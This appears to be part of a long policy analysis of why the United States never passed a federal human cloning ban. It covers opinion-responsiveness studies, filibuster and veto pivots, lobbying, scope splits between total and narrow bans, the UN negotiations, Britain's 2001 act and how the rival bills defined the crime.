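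When 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43 per cent of the time. Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and found that changes happened 47 per cent of the time when at least 80 per cent of middle earners favoured them, and 52 per cent of the time when at least 80 per cent of the affluent did. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time. So a proposal with overwhelming support was about twice as likely to succeed as an unpopular one, but its chances were only about even. Somewhat more than 80 per cent of the public opposed cloning a child, but a ban on it could easily fail without any unusual cause.

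Gilens and Page also drew the much stronger conclusion that average citizens have little or no influence of their own. Their statistical model included the preferences of middle earners and the affluent, and the positions of major interest groups. The coefficient, which measures how strongly each is associated with policy change when the others are held constant, was 0.03 for middle earners, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

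Bashir objects that middle earners and the affluent want such similar things that the model can't reliably separate their influence. Support in the two groups had a correlation of 0.94 across the proposals, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When Bashir simulated data in which middle earners had a true coefficient of about 0.4, Gilens and Page's method estimated it as essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Bashir also found that middle earners got the outcome they wanted on 47 per cent of the 185 proposals where the two groups took opposite sides.

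Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a different problem, in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these, the proposals that the affluent liked more became policy more often, whatever their level of support. Because of how Gilens selected proposals, they also tended to have fewer poor supporters. Pooling them with the proposals that the poor liked more makes support among the poor seem irrelevant, even though it matters within each set, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Enns simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor, applied Gilens's method, and got almost exactly Gilens's result.

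Enns finds that public opinion as a whole and the positions of interest groups both predict policy, with effects of similar size. Enns does not claim to have shown that rich and poor have equal influence, because their preferences are too alike to settle the matter with these data.

The data also do not cover the very rich, since a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022. In an exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) said it was hard to imagine that influence didn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top, and Enns agreed.

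Opinion on cloning for medical treatments did differ by income. In the ABC News poll of August 2001, large majorities of both rich and poor people wanted human cloning to be illegal. But 75 per cent of people with incomes under $25,000 also wanted cloning for medical treatments to be illegal, while 55 per cent of those with incomes over $100,000 wanted it to be legal. Cloning for medical treatments stayed legal, as Gilens and Page would expect, but so would anyone who thinks existing law usually survives regardless of who supports it.

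### Why a majority is often too few

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the vote that decides a bill's fate is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, so gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. This explanation for why existing law survives doesn't depend on whose opinions count. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his model as a sequence of moves. The member in the middle proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator whose vote would complete the three-fifths majority then decides whether to end debate. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

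The following simplified example leaves out the House. Suppose that 100 senators are numbered by how strictly they want to regulate some technology, from 1, who wants almost no restriction, to 100, who wants the strictest possible ban. Each wants a law exactly as strict as his or her own number and, given two options, votes for the closer one. Current law also falls somewhere on this scale.

If senators are numbered from 1, who wants the loosest law, to 100, who wants the strictest, a 51-vote rule would let the Senate change any law except one already between the positions of senators 50 and 51. Under a 60-vote rule, making a law stricter takes the votes of senators 41 through 100, and making it looser takes the votes of senators 1 through 60. If the current law is between the positions of senators 41 and 60, senator 41 will oppose making it stricter and senator 60 will oppose making it looser,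 so it won't change. If the president vetoes anything stricter than current law, supporters of a stricter law need 67 votes to override the veto, so they have to win over senator 34 as well.

| Rule | Votes needed for a stricter law | Existing laws that the Senate can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 and 51 |
| 60 votes to end debate | 60 | 41 to 60 |
| 60 votes to end debate, and a president who vetoes stricter laws | 67 | 34 to 60 |

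If the law is at 34 and a sponsor proposes a ban at 50, senators 43 to 100 prefer the ban. That is 58 votes, a majority but two short of cloture. The sponsor can water the ban down to 44 and get 61 votes, which ends the filibuster but is six votes short of overriding the veto. Watering it down further will not help, because senator 34 prefers the law as it is.

The Senate was in a similar position in 2002. The total ban had Bush's support and so needed 60 votes, but it was well short. The narrow ban may have had nearly 60, but Bush opposed it, and overriding a veto would have taken 67 votes in the Senate and two thirds of the House.

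Many supporters of a total ban on cloning preferred no law to a narrow one, whereas in the model a senator who wants a strict ban always prefers a weak ban to none. In this respect, passing a cloning ban was even harder than the model suggests.

### How often any proposal becomes law

Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and in recent Congresses the share has been closer to 2 per cent. By that standard, the failure of the cloning bills needs no special explanation. Members introduced twelve different cloning bills in 2001 and 2002, and if each had had an independent 3 per cent chance of becoming law, the chance of all twelve failing would have been about 70 per cent.

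But this is a poor comparison, because most bills never have serious backing and many are rival or duplicate versions of one another. Congress was never going to enact more than one of those twelve. It is better to count proposals than bills. Of the 1,779 proposed policy changes in Gilens's data, 588 (33 per cent) happened within four years. Pollsters tend to ask about proposals already in the news, so this rate is probably too high for proposals in general, but it is reasonable for a ban that has reached the front pages.

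Ten years passed between Dolly and the last House vote on cloning, or two and a half of Gilens's four-year periods. If a very popular proposal has a 47 per cent chance of being adopted in each period, it will fail for ten years about one time in five. The real chance of failure is probably higher, because the periods aren't independent and most opponents who stop a bill in one Congress are still there in the next. It was therefore somewhat unlikely, but not extraordinary, that such a popular ban had not passed by 2007.

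It is hard to say whether bans fail more often than other proposals, because Gilens grouped his proposals by policy area, such as social welfare or religious and moral questions, and gave no separate rate for bans. Bans may be harder to pass because they create obvious losers, who have strong reason to organise, and must define exactly what is a crime. But they need very little federal money, which removes one of the usual objections to a new law. The cloning bans also did better than most bills, since the House passed one twice and most bills never get out of committee.

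### Lobbying and the advantage of existing law

Money is the most popular explanation for why Congress ignores the public. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three other political scientists, is the largest study of the subject. It followed a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government, each for up to four years. Baumgartner (2008) reported that these issues had 214 sides, or about two per issue, and 2,221 important advocates. Forty per cent were themselves government officials, and the rest were outside lobbyists. Human cloning was among the issues on which the project kept files.

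Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The resources on each side explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between the campaigns that succeeded and those that didn't. A review for the Cato Institute notes that business groups had more money and lobbyists, but this had little relation to outcomes. One reason, according to a commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, is that both sides often had large resources. Persistence did help, as policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two.

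This seems to contradict Gilens and Page, who found that interest groups have a substantial effect, and the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) presents the two studies as a paradox. The studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Gilens and Page counted how many powerful groups supported and opposed a change, while Baumgartner and colleagues asked whether the richer side won. A broad coalition isn't necessarily rich, and money doesn't help much if the president supports the other side.

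For a proposed ban, the 60 per cent figure matters more than the finding about money. A group lobbying against a ban wins whenever policy stays the same, as it does on most issues.

### The campaign to protect research cloning

The campaign against the total ban on cloning began in earnest after the House passed Dave Weldon's bill in July 2001. The next month the American Society for Cell Biology, which represents researchers, warned in a briefing, *House Votes to Criminalize Cloning* (2001), that the bill would stop Americans from using treatments developed abroad, because it also banned imports of anything made with the technique. This emphasis was shrewd because it turned a dispute about laboratories into one about patients.

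In January 2002 a small group of lobbyists for the biotechnology industry, scientific societies and patient organisations such as the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation began to meet. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research led the effort. Its president, Michael Manganiello, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "battling a science fiction genre that had existed for 40 years". They worried about films like *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a scientist tries to clone Hitler.

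Supporters of therapeutic cloning avoided that term where they could and instead said "somatic cell nuclear transfer", "nuclear transplantation" or "regenerative medicine". Some senators followed. Arlen Specter said at a hearing in May that therapeutic cloning "isn't cloning at all". Former senator Connie Mack, who opposed abortion, argued that the procedure didn't create an embryo either, because no sperm had fertilised the egg. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee called the new terms "linguistic cloaking devices". His own side chose its words just as carefully and talked about "human embryo farms". Both sides were right to think that vocabulary mattered, because poll results changed considerably when questions used the word "embryo".

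The coalition also used ordinary lobbying methods. It worked with patients around the country to place more than 30 opinion pieces in newspapers. Forty Nobel laureates signed a letter, former President Ford wrote his own, and Muhammad Ali, Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve testified against the total ban.

A separate group, CuresNow, focused on one senator, Orrin Hatch. Its founders were two couples from the film industry who both had children with juvenile diabetes. They agreed to pay for a television advertisement in Utah and elsewhere, and a Democratic Senate aide told the newspaper that they had assured Hatch that there were groups ready to answer his anti-abortion constituents. Hatch became a sponsor of the narrow ban, which made it easier for other opponents of abortion to support it. In this case, a few highly motivated people had more influence than the millions who disliked the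 idea of cloning, because the parents of sick children had a reason to spend their own money and time on a single vote.

Tom Daschle, who controlled the Senate's schedule, also changed his mind. In 2001 he had said he was uncomfortable with cloning even for research. By June 2002 he thought the Senate should encourage research cloning with more federal money, and said he hadn't at first appreciated the scientific opportunities.

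It is uncertain how much of this the campaign caused. People on both sides told the Los Angeles Times that it had worked, and David Prentice, a biologist who advised senators opposed to cloning, admitted that the other side had "done a better job". But both sides may have overstated its effect, since winning lobbyists like to take credit and losing ones like to blame their opponents' publicity. The majority who wanted a ban also had powerful allies in the president, the Catholic Church and the anti-abortion movement. And support for a complete ban in the Ipsos poll had fallen by nine points between June and December 2001, before the coalition held its first meeting on what to call cloning.

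## Agreement on the goal, disagreement on the scope

Almost everyone who fought over the cloning bills wanted to stop people from cloning a child, but they disagreed about whether a ban should also forbid making cloned embryos for research. This is an example of a coalition split over scope, in which most members want to outlaw the same core act but disagree about what else the law must include, and many in each camp would rather have no law than the other camp's bill.

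People who oppose a ban want the act to stay legal, so they prefer no law. When a coalition agrees on a ban but splits over its scope, each member wants some version of the ban, but nearly all prefer no law to a rival version.

A split over scope also differs from ordinary bargaining. *Rejecting Compromise*, by Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, describes a legislature considering raising a tobacco tax from $1 a pack to $1.50. Some members who want $2 may vote no because the increase is too small, but even they prefer $1.50 to $1. Anderson and colleagues call this a half-loaf offer, meaning a proposal that moves policy part of the way toward what a member wants. When a coalition splits over scope, by contrast, each camp thinks the other's bill would make the law worse.

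### A model with three outcomes

Suppose the Senate can end up with a total ban on cloning human embryos, a narrow ban on cloning children, or no law. The total ban is the first choice of 42 senators and the narrow ban is the first choice of the other 58, and a bill needs 60 votes to pass. The table shows how many senators would vote for each bill over no law, depending on whether each camp prefers the other's bill to no law.

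| Rankings | Votes for the total ban | Votes for the narrow ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp prefers no law to the other's bill | 42 | 58 | No law |
| Two total-ban supporters rank the narrow ban second | 42 | 60 | Narrow ban |
| All 42 total-ban supporters rank the narrow ban second | 42 | 100 | Narrow ban |
| All 58 narrow-ban supporters rank the total ban second | 100 | 58 | Total ban |
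| Each camp ranks the other's bill second | 100 | 100 | Either ban |

In the first row, all 100 senators want to make it a crime to clone a child, but the Senate still can't pass a ban. The narrow ban needs two more votes from the other side, while the total ban needs 18. If the president threatens to veto the narrow ban, as Bush's opposition implied, it needs 67 votes, including nine from the other side. The last row shows ordinary bargaining, where both sides gain from a deal and only have to agree on which one.

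The figures of 42 and 58 come from counts the Los Angeles Times reported in June 2002, and they are very uncertain. People with a stake in the outcome supplied both counts, and both could be right only if almost every senator had decided, yet about 12 were then undecided. If the camps were 50 and 50, the narrow ban would have needed ten senators to switch sides.

In Keith Krehbiel's model, laws run from loosest to strictest, so the narrow ban falls between no law and the total ban. The first row of the table doesn't fit that scale. Many supporters of the total ban preferred no law to the narrow ban because they thought the narrow ban would give research cloning the approval of Congress. Their order puts no law in the middle, between the narrow ban and the total ban.

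In 2002 Sam Brownback feared that supporters of his total ban would turn to the narrow ban once the total ban had lost. That fear makes sense only if some of them preferred the narrow ban to no ban. The Senate may therefore have been closer to the table's second row than its first, but the talks over the order of votes left this untested.

### Why a camp refuses part of what it wants

After the House voted down Diana DeGette's narrow cloning ban in June 2007, Dave Weldon, the total ban's sponsor, said that in this case "half a loaf is worse" than none, according to UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007). Many of his side's arguments in the debate don't support that conclusion. Weldon said that research cloning would create a huge demand for human eggs and that poor women would risk their health to supply them. This is a reason to ban research cloning, but DeGette replied in the Congressional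 Record that it was already legal, so any such harm could happen with or without her bill.

The objection that a narrow ban would condemn cloned embryos to death supports Weldon's conclusion. A cloned embryo can survive only if a doctor puts it into a uterus, and the narrow ban would have made that a crime. Joseph Pitts, who led the opposition on the floor, said cloned embryos would be "required by law to die". The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender had written in 2002 that such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Opponents called narrow bans "clone-and-kill" bills.

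DeGette's text did not order anyone to destroy an embryo, and The New Atlantis notes that a laboratory could keep one frozen forever. She said it defied logic to oppose a ban on cloning in order to save cloned embryos. In practice she was probably right, because laboratories that cloned embryos for research had no plans to implant them. But people who believe that a cloned embryo is a human being could reasonably refuse to vote for a law that forbids implanting it, the only way to save it.

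Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, tried to avoid the problem with a 2001 bill that made it a crime to carry out cloning with the intention of implanting the result. The offence was the cloning itself, so the bill did not forbid anyone to implant an embryo that already existed. The New Atlantis describes it as a middle ground, since it neither required nor prohibited the destruction of cloned embryos. But it left research cloning legal, and it did not pass.

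Supporters of a total ban also doubted that a narrow ban would work. Christopher Smith, a New Jersey Republican, said nobody could tell a cloned embryo from one made by in vitro fertilisation, and asked whether the House was willing to jail a woman carrying a cloned baby. His argument is a good reason to think a narrow ban would achieve little, but such a ban would be worse than none only if it also did harm.

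The research camp also preferred no law to the other side's bill. The total ban would have made a laboratory procedure a crime whatever the scientist's purpose. The day before the House vote in 2001, Carl Feldbaum, president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main trade group, endorsed the narrow ban and called cloning a child "morally repugnant". But he said Congress must protect a technique that might produce insulin-secreting cells for diabetics and nervous tissue for people with spinal injuries, according to the group's *BIO Supports Cloning Legislation That "Protects Our Ethics and Our Science"* (2001). His members could accept having no law because none of them wanted to clone a child.

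### Strategic disagreement

Politicians may also refuse a partial win because of how it would affect the next fight. In *Strategic Disagreement*, a book on stalemate in American politics, the political scientist Gilmour describes politicians who would rather disagree than settle. They worry that a compromise would betray loyal supporters, give up their advantage on an issue before an election, and make a full win harder to get later.

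This last worry fits the cloning dispute well. Far more people feared cloned babies than cloned cells. Once Congress banned cloning babies, total-ban supporters would have had to make their case against medical research alone, where the polls were much closer. Keeping the two bans together made sense if they expected to win soon. In 2002 they had the House and the president and needed only the Senate. It made less sense by 2007, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a total ban had little chance. But Weldon still opposed the narrow ban, which suggests that he meant what he said about embryos and was not just waiting for a better moment.

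Fear of voters may have mattered too. Anderson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and city officials and found that between 13 and 23 per cent rejected compromises that offered them part of what they wanted. Those who expected their voters to punish compromise were more likely to reject these offers, and they mostly feared primary voters. In experiments with a sample of the public, most primary voters rewarded compromise. But about a third of a legislator's primary voters opposed the particular deal and would punish the legislator for supporting it.

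Ordinary reluctance to compromise on this scale could not have stopped a narrow ban on cloning. If 23 per cent of the 42 total-ban supporters in the model refused the narrow ban, the other 32 would vote for it and it would get 90 votes. To block it, at least 41 of the 42 would have to refuse. In the House in 2007, 182 of the 196 Republicans who voted, about 93 per cent, refused the narrow ban. Even at that rate, three of the 42 senators would accept it, giving it 61 votes, enough for cloture but not to override a veto. The comparison is rough because the officials in the surveys were not members of Congress or voting on embryos. But such a high rate of refusal suggests that most total-ban supporters didn't see the narrow ban even as a partial gain.

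A land dispute in Utah shows how a partial measure can fail even when everyone agrees on the direction. In 2000 Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of desert canyons, from oil and gas leasing and some off-road driving. The Clinton administration and local officials supported it, but an environmental group opposed it because it didn't give the land full wilderness status. Members of Congress who wanted more protection won an amendment to ban off-road vehicles from parts of the area, and Cannon withdrew the bill. For almost 20 years, the land had much weaker protection than his bill would have given it.

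### Amendments meant to kill a bill

When a bill's opponents can't defeat it directly, they may try to add something its supporters can't accept. Political scientists call this a killer amendment. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets out when it can work. A majority must prefer the original bill to current law, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer current law to the amended bill.

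Three members are enough to produce a cycle in which a majority prefers the original bill to current law, current law to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original. Ann ranks the original bill first, current law second and the amended bill third. Ben ranks the amended bill first, the original second and current law third. Carol ranks current law first, the amended bill second and the original third. Carol proposes the amendment, and it passes with her vote and Ben's. Ann and Carol then vote down the amended bill, which leaves current law in place.

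Ben could have stopped this by voting against an amendment that he liked. Members usually see the danger and vote that way, so killer amendments rarely work. They tend to succeed only when constituents care so much about the subject that members dare not vote against the amendment, even to save the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 and found only five amendments that seemed to qualify. Members suspect the tactic far more often. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from just two Congresses in the 1990s.

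In 2001 the House preferred a total ban on cloning both to a narrow ban and to no law, and in 2007 it preferred no law to the narrow ban. Taken together, and ignoring changes in membership, these votes rank the total ban first, no law second and the narrow ban last, which is also Weldon's order. The rival bills therefore did not defeat each other through a voting cycle, in which every option loses to another. The total ban passed the House and stalled in the Senate, where members had different views.

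A cloning ban could also be used as an amendment to kill a different bill. The day after the 2007 vote on DeGette's narrow ban, the House was due to consider a bill to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. In January, opponents of an earlier version had tried to send it back to committee with a provision on cloning, and some Democrats had voted with them. UPI reported that Republicans were threatening to try again and that a cloning amendment could kill the bill. Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who had supported stem cell funding, accused the Democrats of bringing up the narrow ban so that their members could vote for a cloning ban one day and against the amendment the next. DeGette said that colleagues had asked her after the January debate for a chance to address reproductive cloning. Both accounts may be true. If Barton was right, DeGette's bill could serve that purpose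 even if it failed.

### Three accounts of who was to blame

The Witherspoon Council, the group of scholars that produced The New Atlantis's study, favours a total ban and thinks a scientist has cloned a human being as soon as the cloned embryo is made. It therefore does not consider a bill that leaves that step legal to be a cloning ban, whatever its title. The House passed a total ban twice, but the Senate let it die while supporters of a narrow ban offered bills that protected the making of cloned embryos.

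The Center for Genetics and Society, which wants a ban on reproductive cloning and is also wary of research cloning, blames abortion politics and the biotechnology lobby for the lack of a federal ban. It considers these the two most obvious differences between the United States and countries that have passed bans. Anti-abortion groups wanted to forbid any work on embryos, while supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticise research cloning in case this raised the embryo's moral status. The industry opposed a ban on both kinds of cloning and did nothing to help pass a ban on reproductive cloning alone, which it said it supported. The Center complains that few senators discussed anything beyond medical progress and the rights of the embryo.

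Scientific, medical and biotechnology groups denounced reproductive cloning but opposed any restriction on research cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress, a cloning stalemate* (2004). In their view, Congress could at any time have banned the abuse that everybody condemned, but failed to because their opponents insisted on banning medical research with it. DeGette told the House in 2007 that reproductive cloning was still legal because "the other side" made false arguments that complicated a simple bill.

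The 1998 Senate vote fits the Witherspoon Council's account, since supporters of research cloning blocked the total ban before the Senate could debate it. It also fits the Center for Genetics and Society's complaint about the industry, because nobody pushed for the narrow ban afterwards. The vote gives little support to the research groups' position, because total-ban supporters never had a chance to vote down the narrow ban that year, though their party controlled the Senate's schedule.

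In 2001, 178 House members voted for the narrow ban. After it failed, the total ban was the only one left, and 158 of the 178 (89 per cent) voted against it, preferring no law to the other side's bill. Abortion politics explains much of the division but not all of it, since eight Democrats with perfect records on abortion rights voted for the total ban.

The 2007 vote fits the research groups' account best. The House considered only the narrow ban, and almost all the Republicans and 31 Democrats voted against it. Biotechnology lobbying can't explain this defeat, because the industry supported that kind of bill. Anti-abortion groups had campaigned against it, and some members also objected to the rushed procedure. Barton thought hearings and a markup could have produced a bill that Weldon and DeGette would both support. Weldon had said the narrow ban would lose under the normal procedure too.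 The Weldon bill had gone through hearings and a markup in 2001 without producing a consensus.

Each camp is right to blame the other for the votes the other blocked. About nine in ten narrow-ban supporters opposed the total ban in 2001, and about nine in ten Republicans opposed the narrow ban in 2007. Of the three explanations, the Center for Genetics and Society's point about abortion is the most useful because it applies to all three votes. Its point about industry explains why the research camp fought hard against a total ban but did little to pass a narrow one.

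### The United Nations negotiations

The same split appeared at the United Nations, which has no filibuster and no Republican or Democratic party. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty to ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning until later. Both countries had already outlawed research cloning, but they thought a treaty banning both kinds would never win broad enough agreement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. They hoped the United States would voice its objections but not block the plan.

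The United States lobbied against it instead, and by late 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning as well, enough to prevent a consensus. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani 2006), an account by a lawyer in the UN's legal office, reports that ten of the original resolution's sponsors, including Italy, Spain and Portugal, later opposed its approach. In 2003 the German parliament told its diplomats to change position because many members thought a narrow treaty would seem to approve of research cloning, an objection very close to Weldon's.

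By October 2004 the UN General Assembly's legal committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica's would have led to a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium's would have banned reproductive cloning without exception and let each country ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Countries that wanted a total ban could still have banned all cloning at home under Belgium's draft. Yet Brahic, a reporter for the science news site SciDev.Net, counted 62 countries behind Costa Rica's draft and only 22 behind Belgium's.

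But the 62 countries could not produce a useful treaty without the countries that had the laboratories. Britain said it would neither negotiate nor sign a treaty that banned research cloning, according to a United Nations (2004) press release. Singapore's delegate blamed the stalemate on "an all-or-nothing attitude". China offered to drop its objection to including rules on research cloning in the treaty, which it called an important concession.

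A 1998 European agreement banned the creation of genetically identical human beings and let each country decide what counted as a human being. Arsanjani reports that some delegates suggested similarly vague wording for the UN, but supporters of a total ban refused it. The compromises of 2003 had failed in much the same way, because each was too permissive for one side, too restrictive for the other, or both.

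The committee had already come within one vote of starting talks on a total ban. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. After that nobody expected a binding treaty. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity, a phrase that each government could interpret in its own way. Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it, although both banned research cloning at home.

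The negotiations show that disagreement over scope can stop a ban even without the Senate's rules, though the need for a treaty that the main scientific countries would sign had a similar effect to a 60-vote threshold. This is not a fully independent test, because the United States led the campaign for a total ban and brought its domestic dispute to the talks. But Costa Rica, Italy and the German parliament also chose to risk getting no treaty, for their own reasons.

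### Britain's ban of 2001

The British Parliament banned reproductive cloning in 13 days. The government had believed that its 1990 embryo law already covered cloning, because work with embryos required a licence and the regulator would not license the cloning of a child. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged this in court, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court held that the law covered only embryos made by fertilisation, which left cloning unregulated.

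The government introduced a bill on 21 November and it became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001). The act makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, and it does not mention research.

MPs raised many of the same objections as in Washington. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, said the bill ignored a more urgent gap in the law, which now let anyone clone embryos without a licence. Opponents of embryo research proposed an amendment to stop the bill, but it lost by 288 to 49, according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, the official record of the debate. The Commons then passed the bill without a recorded vote.

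Liam Fox, the Conservative spokesman, personally opposed all embryonic stem cell research, so in Washington he might well have voted with Weldon. But he did not oppose the British bill, which he said was not "an appropriate vehicle" for people who wanted to go further. He asked the government to promise a full bill on the other issues if it lost its appeal against the court's ruling, saying that many members could not support the government otherwise, and the minister nodded.

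The British government could make such a promise because it controlled the parliamentary timetable. This answers one of Gilmour's worries, that accepting a partial ban now makes a total ban harder to get, since Fox could expect another chance to argue for the rest. In 2002 Daschle had postponed his promised cloning vote from February to June, and total-ban supporters had little reason to trust that another vote would follow. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics and fertility charity, the British government won its appeal and the House of Lords later confirmed that the 1990 law covered cloned embryos, so the full bill was never needed.

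Parliament had also settled the question of research first. The Commons in December 2000 and the Lords in January 2001 voted by large majorities to allow stem cell research on embryos under licence. A narrow ban therefore gave supporters of research nothing new, and opponents of research had already lost that argument. In 2007 DeGette's co-sponsor, Chris Murphy, also tried to separate the two questions, saying that the House could debate research later that week. But Congress had never settled the research question, so supporters of a total ban still had a reason to reject a narrow one.

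The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from opinion rather than institutions. The government had a large majority and had told its members to vote for the bill, so it could have won even if every opponent had behaved like Weldon. The lack of a recorded vote is some evidence that the opponents did not behave that way.

### Why reprogrammed cells did not lead to a deal

In 2006 scientists in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 teams in Japan and the United States did the same with human cells. This technique, called reprogramming, needs no egg or embryo, and it produces cells that match the patient, which had been the main promise of research cloning. If scientists no longer needed cloned embryos, the research camp had less reason to block a total ban.

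No deal followed, and the total bans proposed in 2009 and 2013 never got a vote. Without a vote, any explanation of why they failed is partly guesswork, but the model helps.

The discovery of a new source of stem cells gave research supporters less reason to refuse the total ban, but it did not change total-ban supporters' objection to the narrow ban, which was about what it meant for embryos. The total ban, however, was further from passing than the narrow one. In the model, it needs 18 converts from the other camp, while the narrow ban needs two.

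Many research supporters also had objections that did not depend on cloning's usefulness. Scientists disliked the prospect of prison for using a laboratory technique, and supporters of abortion rights did not want a federal law that treated an early embryo as a person. Cloning was not yet useless, either. Some laboratories evidently still thought it worth pursuing, since the first successful experiments with human cells came in 2013, six years after reprogramming had worked in them.

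Reprogramming also made the issue less urgent. Fewer laboratories wanted to clone embryos, so both supporters of a total ban and the industry had less at stake. In 2009, the National Institutes of Health removed another source of conflict by refusing to fund research on stem cells from cloned embryos. President Obama called cloning to produce children "profoundly wrong" that year, but he did not need a new law to keep federal money away from it. Compromise had probably become easier for both sides, but neither had much reason left to seek it.

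## Defining the forbidden act

Once the supporters of a ban agree on its scope, someone has to put it into words that a court can apply. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. In Canada, a missing definition delayed part of the 2004 law on assisted reproduction. The law made it a crime to do research on an embryo without its donor's consent but, as Herder pointed out in *Donate a definition*, left the meaning of "donor" to later regulations. Most of the law's prohibitions took effect in April 2004, but this one did not, because the government had not yet written those regulations, according to its guide, *An Overview of Key Provisions of the Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004).

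### Technique, purpose and result

A ban on a technique, such as somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), is easy to enforce, but it also outlaws harmless uses and leaves every other method of reaching the same result legal. A ban on a purpose allows the harmless uses, but prosecutors have to prove what the scientist intended.

A ban on a result makes it a crime to produce that result, such as a cloned embryo, by any method, so people can't get around the ban by switching methods. But the drafter has to define the result so that it includes everything objectionable and nothing else. If the forbidden result is a birth, the police may not learn of the crime until the child is born.

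Dave Weldon's total ban of 2001 defined human cloning by both a technique and a result. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001), gives the full text. The technique was "asexual reproduction" by putting nuclear material from a somatic cell into an egg whose own nuclear material had been removed or inactivated. The result had to be "a living organism (at any stage of development)" that was "genetically virtually identical" to a human organism, living or dead. The words "at any stage of development" made the ban total, because they covered an embryo in a dish. The ban applied only to people who acted knowingly, whatever their reason.

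James Greenwood's narrow ban, the *Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001), defined the crime by its purpose. It would have prohibited using somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT) or its product "to initiate a pregnancy or with the intent to initiate a pregnancy". Scientists could still have cloned embryos for research if they registered and signed a statement that they knew the law and would not break it.

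Brian Kerns's U.S. House bill, the *Ban on Human Cloning Act* (2001), would have made it a crime to carry out somatic cell nuclear transfer "with the intent of implanting the resulting cellular product into a uterus". It would have been easy to evade. If one scientist cloned an embryo for research and a doctor later obtained and implanted it, neither would have committed the crime, because the scientist never intended an implantation and the doctor never did any cloning. The bill also covered only eggs whose nucleus had been "removed", so a scientist who disabled the nucleus but left it in place could have claimed to be within the law.

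Diana DeGette's narrow ban, proposed in 2007, defined human cloning as implanting the product of SCNT "into a uterus or the functional equivalent of a uterus", according to the Congressional Record. Because the crime was the implantation itself, prosecutors would not have had to prove what anyone planned to do. The phrase "functional equivalent" would also have covered an artificial womb, which Greenwood's word "pregnancy" might not have.

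Canada defined illegal cloning by its result. The Government of Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2012) forbids anyone to knowingly create a human clone "by using any technique", or to transplant one into a person, an animal or an artificial device. It defines a human clone as an embryo that, through manipulation, has a full set of chromosomes from a single human being, foetus or embryo, living or dead. This definition, still in force in June 2026, does not mention eggs or the transfer of a nucleus.

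### Four hard cases

The table applies these texts to four cases that a drafter might not have considered. The American bills never became law, so no court has interpreted them, and some entries are only the most likely reading.

| Text | Research cloning | Mitochondrial replacement | Splitting an embryo | Cloning without an egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weldon, 2001 | Crime | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
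| Greenwood, 2001 | Legal if registered | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Kerns, 2001 | Legal | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
| DeGette, 2007 | Legal | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
| Canada, 2004 | Crime | Probably a crime | Crime | Crime |

Mitochondrial replacement is a treatment for women who would otherwise pass on a disease through their mitochondria. In one version, doctors fertilise the woman's egg and then move its nuclear DNA into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child inherits nuclear DNA from both parents and mitochondria from the donor, so it is not a clone, but the method is a nuclear transfer.

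Weldon's bill probably allowed this, because it defined asexual reproduction as reproduction that doesn't begin with the union of egg and sperm. Greenwood's bill expressly exempted "mitochondrial, cytoplasmic, or gene therapy". The Kerns and DeGette bills covered only the nucleus of a "somatic cell". Neither defined the term, and biologists don't normally count a fertilised egg as a somatic cell.

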